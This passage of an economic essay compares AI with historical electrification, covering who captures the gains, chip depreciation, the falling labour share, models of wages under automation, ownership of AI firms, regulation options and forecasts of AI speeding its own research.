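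Companies that build applications on other firms' models are perhaps in the weakest position. A start-up that sells a coding assistant pays the lab that supplies its model for every request its customers make, and that lab may sell a rival product. Anthropic, for example, sells makers of coding tools access to its Claude models and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code.

The figure for users comes from the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools for a month. The average was $98, and about 82 million American adults used the tools. The main suppliers took in about $7 billion from American users that year, so users received over nine-tenths of the combined value, much as Nordhaus would predict. But people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The suppliers were also subsidising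 free use, which may not last.

Some people pay for AI without using it. Data centres are driving up demand for electricity, and in Pennsylvania, where companies are building many of them, the average power bill rose 13% in a year. Phenomenal World attributes much of the strain to decades of poor planning, but data centres have made it worse.

### Cheap to use, expensive to build

Buying AI is like buying electricity from a utility. Reichardt found that purchased power helped small factories by replacing the fixed cost of a steam engine with a bill that depended on use. An accountant working alone can likewise pay a few dollars for AI without owning a data centre, so buying AI should favour small firms.

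So far, however, large firms use AI more. They may have more to gain from it, but adopting AI also still has a fixed cost, because somebody has to connect it to the firm's records, check its work and train the staff. If this costs $50,000, that is $5,000 per person in a firm of ten and $100 per person in a firm of 500. As AI gets better at setting itself up, this cost should fall and small firms should benefit more.

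Building a leading model, by contrast, favors large firms. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train and 2 cents per task to run. A lab that sells 100 billion tasks needs to charge 6 cents per task to cover its costs, while a lab that sells 20 billion needs to charge 22 cents. A few large labs should therefore win. But once both models exist, either lab gains from a sale at any price above 2 cents, so a price war could prevent both from recovering the cost of training.

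Electricity companies also competed at first. Chicago had thirty central-station companies in 1892 but eventually had only one, and regulation then guaranteed it a profit. In AI, by contrast, investors have kept several labs competing. As long as they do, users get AI for less than it costs to develop, and the investors bear the loss.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two possible outcomes in a November speech, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If AI companies keep competing, AI could become cheap and available everywhere, as the internet did. If a handful of companies win, the gains could go mainly to their owners. IANS's *US* (2026) reported that Barr said competition had kept access fairly broad so far.

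Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, limit what labs can charge, just as a factory's own generator once limited what a utility could charge. The best ones trail the leading models by some months, so a firm that needs only last year's performance can refuse to pay much more than the cost of computing, which is falling quickly. Labs can charge high prices only for what open-weight models can't yet do. In Nordhaus's terms, labs may keep a large share of the gain at first but lose it very quickly.

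Chipmakers' profits should last longer. Rivals can't easily match Nvidia's software, and only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so buyers compete for a limited supply. But Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Nvidia's high profit margin gives other companies a reason to do the same. A chip shortage also helps the large cloud companies, which can order years ahead, and makes it harder for small labs to compete.

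Labs can also keep their best models to themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The stated reason is safety, and the company gives up sales by waiting. But a lab that uses a stronger model than it sells could gain an advantage over its own customers. Power companies had no equivalent advantage, because all their customers got the same electricity.

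Kshirsagar thinks AI suppliers can keep more of their customers' gains than utilities could. No regulator limits what they charge, they can see which uses of AI are succeeding, and they can enter those businesses themselves. The first difference matters less while labs compete, since a price per token, like a price per kilowatt-hour, doesn't rise when the customer's profits do. The other two are more worrying, because a utility had no way to learn how a successful cotton mill was run and then open a competing one.

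### Chips age faster than power stations

Kshirsagar estimates that the power stations and lines of the 1920s lasted 40 to 50 years, so customers kept benefiting long after investors had lost their money. Kshirsagar's estimate for AI chips is one to three years. This may be too short, since the large cloud companies have assumed five or six years in their accounts.

The table shows how much yearly income an owner needs from each $1,000 of equipment to recover the money with an 8% return.

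| Useful life | Income needed each year |
|---|---|
| 45 years | $83 |
| 6 years | $216 |
| 3 years | $388 |

If chips last three years instead of six, their owners need almost twice as much income from them each year. The cloud company that bought the chips bears this risk. A shorter life hardly affects Nvidia at first, because it records its profit when it sells the chips.

Kshirsagar argues that an AI crash would therefore leave the public with much less than the collapse of Insull's companies did. A three-year-old chip would be little use to a newcomer competing with the latest equipment. But data-centre buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, and an open-weight model doesn't wear out, though newer ones overtake it. Short-lived chips also make it harder for an early leader to keep profiting from old investments, because every company has to replace them.

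### Is AI lowering workers' share of income?

American workers received 52.8% of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the smallest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits, without adjusting for the self-employed, fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they made up less than half.

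Most of the fall in workers' share of income came before modern AI. The Bureau's measure was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Even if AI caused all of the fall below 54%, it would account for only about 1 of the 13 percentage points lost. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also says the recent productivity gains predate AI.

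Part of the long decline in the labour share comes from how people report income. American tax rules encourage many business owners to take their pay as profit. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* describes research finding that this and related changes explain about a third of the measured fall in recent decades. But the labour share has also fallen in many other countries, which American tax rules can't explain.

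*Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Garga and Olivei, 2026) examines the fall in labor's share of income across many industries since the pandemic. It finds that technology, which here covers much more than AI, played some part. It finds less evidence that firms gained more power over prices, though new technology may have given some firms that power. Profits have also risen sharply in industries that have little to do with selling AI. According to Baker, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, but also by 292% in chemicals and 590% in fossil fuels.

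In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) thinks AI will make the share fall faster even if it replaces few workers. Data centres use a lot of capital and employ very few people. When investors put money into them instead of houses and factories, demand for labour grows more slowly, and so do wages. Krugman doesn't expect this to cause mass unemployment, but thinks real wages could conceivably fall.

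The argument depends on AI taking money from other investment. If savings from abroad paid for the data centres, builders could go on building houses. The argument also applies more to running a data centre than to building one, which takes many electricians and construction workers. Krugman had been more hopeful in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026), written in June, at least about the most extreme forecasts for workers.

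Short-lived chips can also lower the measured labour share without making anyone richer. Suppose a country produces $100, of which workers get $55, replacing worn-out equipment takes $15 and owners keep $30. It then produces $4 more, all of which goes to replacing chips. The labour share falls from 55% to 53%, although owners still keep $30. This can't be the main explanation for the recent fall, because profits have also risen after subtracting replacement costs, and Garga and Olivei find that the labour share has fallen under many definitions.

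### Who owns the suppliers?

Higher profits from AI will go mainly to people who are already rich. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the shares that households hold, and the poorest half own about 1%. If extra profits average $100 per household, a household in the top tenth gets roughly $900 and one in the bottom half about $2. These figures leave out shares that traditional pension funds hold for workers, so the true split is somewhat less unequal.

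Owning shares doesn't always bring control. Insull controlled his companies with a small part of their capital, and Anthropic's founders would do so through the voting structure the company set out when it filed to go public in October 2026. A trust would elect most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas* (2026) adds that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owned about 26% of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Microsoft owned about 27%, though later funding has probably reduced both stakes. Charities could therefore receive an unusually large part of the profits from these two labs.

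Most of the leading AI suppliers are American, so firms elsewhere that use AI send part of their gains abroad. Profits from electricity also went abroad in Latin America, where American and European holding companies owned many of the utilities until governments bought or nationalised most of them. Governments could take over power stations because they had to be near their customers, but a Brazilian firm may use AI that runs in Virginia, where Brazil can't nationalise the data centre.

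Other countries can buy shares, though. Norway's government invests its oil income abroad and has owned a little over 1% of Nvidia in recent years. One percent of Nvidia's current yearly profit is about $2.6 billion, or over $450 for each Norwegian. If Nvidia's shares collapsed, Norway would lose money, as Insull's small shareholders did.

### Would utility regulation suit AI?

Setting AI prices the way states set electricity prices would probably work badly. A kilowatt-hour is the same product every year, but AI keeps changing. Suppose a commission decides in January that a fair price for a million tokens is $10. If the cost of the same performance falls 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the fair price next January will be 77 cents. The commission would also have to decide which training costs customers should cover, and a guaranteed return would reward labs for spending more. While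 several labs compete, price regulation could easily keep prices higher than they would be without it.

Rules about how suppliers treat their customers would be more useful. A government could require labs to offer all customers the same terms, or forbid them to use what they learn from a customer's requests to build a competing product. It could also limit how many layers one company may own, much as the 1935 Act limited holding companies. A firm that designs chips and models together may make both better, and breaking it up would lose that benefit. But the holding companies exploited partial regulation, and AI companies could do the same. If a regulator capped only the price of models, a company that also owned the cloud could charge more for computing.

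Public ownership could serve as a yardstick, as it did for electricity. Switzerland's public universities released an open-weight model called Apertus in 2025, and a larger project of this kind would give every firm an alternative to the private labs. Kshirsagar supports public access to computing for similar reasons. But a yardstick works only if customers would switch to it, and Apertus was far behind the best private models when it came out. A public model would also need constant spending, because it would have to be replaced every year or so, whereas the TVA's first dam has produced power for ninety years.

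## Does the comparison survive if AI can do most human work?

Electric motors drove machines that people designed, ran and repaired. Factories no longer needed people to carry materials, but they needed more mechanics, engineers and clerks, whose jobs motors could not do. AI may be able to do those jobs and to design and repair other AI systems. This is the most important difference between the two technologies, because most of what workers gained from electrification depended on employers wanting people for other work.

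### New jobs that AI can also do

The economist David Autor and three colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. New work like this, which people often cite as the reason technology doesn't leave workers idle, doesn't always arrive fast enough. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, cites estimates that new tasks roughly made up for those people lost to machines from 1947 to 1987, but for only about half of those lost from 1987 to 2017.

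Workers' share of income would fall a long way if no new tasks offset automation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the simulated share settles at about 40% in that case, compared with about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to expect a low ratio. They break work down into its smallest pieces, such as reading a result or deciding whether to try again, and argue that a new job is usually a new combination of old pieces. Writing instructions for AI models is a new job, for example, but people were defining goals and checking results long before it existed. An electrician's job in 1900 was also a new combination of old pieces, but motors couldn't do it because it needed eyes, hands and judgement. If AI can already do every piece of a new job, an employer can give the job to AI from the first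 day.

### How easily can AI replace a worker?

The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between workers and machines. Suppose an economy has only two inputs, workers and AI capital, meaning the chips, software and robots that do work. Workers start with 70% of income. If AI capital per worker then becomes *k* times as large:

output per worker = (0.7 + 0.3 × k^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

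labour share = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × k^ρ)

The wage is the labour share times output per worker. The table shows what happens when *k* is 100.

| σ | Labour share | Output per worker, as a multiple of its starting level | Wage, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2% | 30.7 | 1.0 |

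In the first row, AI capital is of little use without people, so when capital grows 100-fold, its owners earn 98% less in total. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares this to hammers, which lose their value when there aren't enough hands to use them. In the third row, the extra capital stays useful and its owners receive most of the income. Wages still rise almost as much as they do when σ is 1, because workers get a smaller share of a much larger total.

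For past machines, σ was probably below 1. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and about 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. But these estimates cover looms, trucks and ordinary software. A machine that could do everything a worker does would have a much higher σ, so we can't determine AI's effects from past estimates alone.

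Autor and Kausik also calculate that the falling labour share caused about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This is possible because workers whose share falls from 60% to 45%, for example, are still better off if output per worker rises by more than a third. But the 16% figure is hard to trust because it depends on the units. Autor and Kausik measure capital in dollars per hour of work. If they had used thousands of dollars, the same formula could imply that a falling labour share lowers wages.

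### What it takes for wages to fall

Wages never fall in the two-input economy, because more AI capital takes nothing away from workers. Economists have long known that machinery can hurt workers in other circumstances. As Krugman recounts, David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that workers had little to fear from machinery, but he had changed his mind by 1821.

AI can lower wages by competing with workers for something else that both need. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) adds ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, to the model. If this capital earns 33% of income and its quantity stays fixed, the wage is proportional to N^(1/σ − 0.33), where N is the combined work of people and AI. More AI therefore lowers the wage only if σ is above about 3. If N grows tenfold, the wage rises by 48% when σ is 2. When σ is 5, it falls by 26% because people and AI have to share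 the same buildings and vehicles. If those also grew tenfold, the wage would rise by 58% with σ at 5.

Unlike buildings, land is in nearly fixed supply. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek points out that land was the scarce input for most of history and that labour became scarce only with the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes labour plentiful again, owners of land, minerals or energy could gain at workers' expense.

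Wages can also fall if machines learn to do people's tasks faster than investors build machines. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In their model, production needs many tasks that can't easily replace one another. People can do all of them, while machines can do a share *f*, which grows over time. With *k* machines per worker and σ between tasks at 0.5:

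output per worker = 1 / (f²/k + (1 − f)²)

wage = (1 − f)² × (output per worker)²

This holds until *f* reaches k/(1 + k). Beyond that point, so little human-only work is left that some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns. In the table, a wage of 1 is what a person could produce without any machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 9 machines per worker | Wage with 99 machines per worker |
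|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 13.4 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 30.3 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If AI could do 90% of human work, building more machines would bring wages back up, because people would again be scarce in the tasks only they can do. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they recover once investors have built enough machines. If AI could do all human work, no number of machines would restore wages. Wages can rise until just before they fall, so a long run of rising wages doesn't show that they are safe.

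Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages, though not about labour's share of income. Once AI can do all work, Restrepo argues, nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to get the same work from computers. If the computing needed to replace a bookkeeper for a year costs $15,000, a bookkeeper can earn at most $15,000. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. But total wages would be higher than before AI, because workers as a group could always withdraw and produce what they used to, so employers would have to pay them at least that much.

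The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Carpenters who wanted to keep working as they did in 2020 would need land, timber and electricity, and might have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo accepts this but thinks the loss would be limited, because AI would also help to produce more energy and other inputs. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that full automation of production would lower the labour share, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

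Restrepo's result and the collapse in the table are also more similar than they seem, because in both, wages can't fall below what people could produce without the new machines. But people today already work with a lot of machinery, so that floor could be far below what they earn now.

### What could happen by 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the next few years. They assume AI affects office, sales, professional and management jobs, but not physical work. They don't say how likely each scenario is. The percentages for output and wages are relative to a 2030 without AI.

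| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in jobs exposed to AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

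In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises but unemployment reaches 11.9%, so workers' total income hardly changes and owners of capital get nearly all the extra output. Keeping the income of workers in exposed jobs at its old level would require transfers of about 9% of national output, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

The wage results depend heavily on how readily investors add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital grows by 3% when its rental price rises by 1%. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would fall by 9.2% instead of rising by 9.7%. If capital were unlimited at the old price, the average wage would rise by 30%. So if AI is going to take over many tasks anyway, a shortage of data centres would leave workers worse off, because each worker would have less capital to work with and its owners could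 charge more for it.

### Would physical work hold out?

The best argument that the electrification record will keep applying is that AI will remain unable to do some tasks, and these will limit total output. In a model like Korinek and Suh's, if AI can do half of all tasks in unlimited amounts while people go on doing the other half as before, output only doubles. If AI can do 90% of tasks, output rises tenfold. Since output depends on the remaining tasks, people who can do them earn a lot.

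Many of these tasks are physical. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* predicts that wages for physical work will be much higher than today if AI can do nearly all mental work before robots catch up. The extreme scenario above has the same result, and in either case an electrician would gain more from AI than a lawyer.

But this would only last until robots could do the work. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress than many colleagues, thinks that by next year AI will be able to control robots doing simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Wiring an old house is much harder than folding laundry, but an apprentice who starts now would want the work to last forty years.

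Inference Magazine also argues that some work will stay human because customers prefer people and because someone must be legally responsible. Legal responsibility seems unlikely to create many jobs, since one person could sign for the work of a thousand AI agents. The argument about preferences is stronger. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do every job.

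Wages could rise even if people spent only a little of their income on human work. Suppose output per person rises tenfold and people spend 10% of their income this way. The labour share falls from 60% to 10%, but total wages rise from 60% of today's output to 100% of it, so the average worker earns two-thirds more.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is so firm. A patient may prefer a human therapist to today's chatbot, but might feel differently about one that matched the world's best therapists and was available at any hour. The history of electricity partly supports this. When sound films arrived in the late 1920s, American cinemas dismissed most of their musicians, and audiences kept coming. But people still pay for concerts, and watch human chess players who would lose to a chess program on a phone. In these cases the performer is part of what the audience is paying for,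 which isn't true of most jobs today.

### Who would own the machines?

If wages became a small part of income, ownership would matter much more than it did in the 1920s. Trammell argues that in the past, saving by the rich partly offset the inequality it created, because more capital made each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable, which raised wages. If machines no longer need workers, this offset disappears, and whoever saves the most and earns the best returns grows steadily richer relative to everyone else.

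Trammell gives a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to about the level of wealth inequality. It would probably go higher, because the assets most likely to gain from AI have fewer owners. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and housing, which isn't used to build or run AI, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. Trammell thinks the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

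Poor countries might also stop catching up with rich ones. North Carolina's cotton mills and Britain's factories did well as latecomers partly because they could combine new equipment with workers they already had. If the equipment no longer needs workers, a country with many workers and little capital loses that advantage.

Trammell concludes that a worldwide progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes this in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), which separates questions that Trammell's essay treats as one, including how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. Wear matters because capital can accumulate without limit only if it produces more than is needed to replace what wears out. If robots earned 30% of their cost each year but lost a third of their value, their owners would get poorer.

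How widely people own capital also affects total spending. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two economies. In the first, few people own the gains, retraining fails and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. In the second, the opposite is true. Automation lowers household consumption in the first and raises it in the second. Rough American data put the current economy near the boundary between them. Because the two sets of assumptions are deliberately different, the result is better evidence of which conditions matter than of where the United States is heading.

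### How fast is AI improving?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, and that the November update, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach a month of full-time work in autumn 2027 and a year in autumn 2028.

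A one-year horizon would not mean that AI could do any job for a year, because the tasks used to measure it are mostly in software and employers usually need more than a 50% success rate. METR also tried tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the tests that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. New jobs often require this kind of judgement, since nobody has yet settled what a good result looks like. But models have been improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

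AI could also speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal company evidence, estimates that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. The published report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

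In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a made-up example of how that could happen, AI research now runs at twice its old speed, and its speed doubles again each time it completes what used to be a year's progress. The next "year" of progress takes six months, the one after takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. However many steps follow, the total never exceeds twelve months.

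In research, too, some tasks may hold back the rest. If half of AI research is thinking and the other half is running experiments on a limited supply of chips, unlimited thinking might only double its speed, just as unlimited AI in half of all tasks only doubled output. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no sign of such a limit so far. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) Korinek and colleagues find that AI adds very little to the economy through faster research by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work. But they leave out some of the feedback between better AI and faster research, and call their estimate probably a lower bound.

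In Restrepo's model, even AI that does all scientific work doesn't cause an explosion in growth. In the long run, output grows at *g* × (1 + 1/β), where *g* is the growth rate of computing and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing grew by 20% a year and β were 2, output would still grow by 30% a year, more than ten times the usual American rate.

### Could schools keep up?

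Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI will be able to do most work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. In the November debate that Patel hosted, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected it in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself until it was better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%.

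A laboratory could develop superintelligence before the economy is fully automated. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Most firms have barely begun to reorganise around the AI they already have.

The table compares these dates with the pace of schooling. It assumes, as in the model by Adão and colleagues, that new entrants replace one worker in 36 each year.

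| Forecast | Year | Share of the workforce that will have started since 2026 | Age of a child who turned six in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Kokotajlo) | 2027 | 3% | 7 |
| Superintelligence (Patel) | 2030 | 11% | 10 |
| Full automation (Erdil's median) | 2040 | 33% | 20 |

The high school movement took twenty years to roughly double graduates' share of the American labour force, which was fast enough to narrow pay gaps. Under all three forecasts, AI would be able to do most jobs in less than twenty years. Even under Erdil's, that would happen before a child starting school now graduates from college.

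AI could help people learn faster, which electricity hardly did. Inference Magazine points to AI tutors, and good ones could shorten training for adults as well as children. But an AI that can teach accounting can probably also do an accountant's work. In the race between education and technology, AI can increase the supply of skill as well as the demand for it, and a firm can copy a trained model in minutes. More schooling can't raise a graduate's pay much if an employer can get the same work from AI for less.

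### What would show that the record no longer applies?

Falling pay in some office jobs or a lower labour share would not prove that AI is different from electrification. Craftsmen lost ground to electric machines, and the labour share was lower in factories that electrified. Korinek and colleagues think that within a year or two the data could be enough to tell which of their scenarios is closest, but nobody can yet rule out any of them.

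The clearest sign that the comparison no longer holds would be firms giving new kinds of work straight to AI. When a firm starts a new product or department, researchers could record how many of the new tasks go to people. If the number of new human tasks per automated task stays near one half, the recent past is still a reasonable guide. If it falls towards zero while firms keep creating new tasks, there is no longer the main reason to expect workers to recover.

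Pay for work that AI can't do is another good test. While people are still a bottleneck, electricians and nurses should earn more as AI takes over other tasks. If their pay stopped rising while output kept growing quickly, people would no longer be scarce. The evidence would be stronger if pay in many occupations began to follow the cost of getting the same work from AI, falling whenever computing got cheaper, as Restrepo's theory implies. A fall in one occupation, such as translation, wouldn't be enough, because displaced workers could still find other work, as carriers did.

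The share of income that goes to AI capital will be harder to interpret. As AI becomes plentiful, this share should eventually shrink if σ is below 1 and keep growing if σ is above 1. But chips earn high returns during a shortage in either case, so this test will work only once supply has caught up with demand.

The comparison would no longer hold at all if machines could reproduce themselves, because making electric motors always took a large workforce. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to measure progress towards such machines. One rough measure would be the hours of human work, from mining to finished product, needed to make each new robot or chip. If that number fell close to zero, capital could grow without workers, and labour shortages would no longer raise pay as they did for factory workers in the 1920s.
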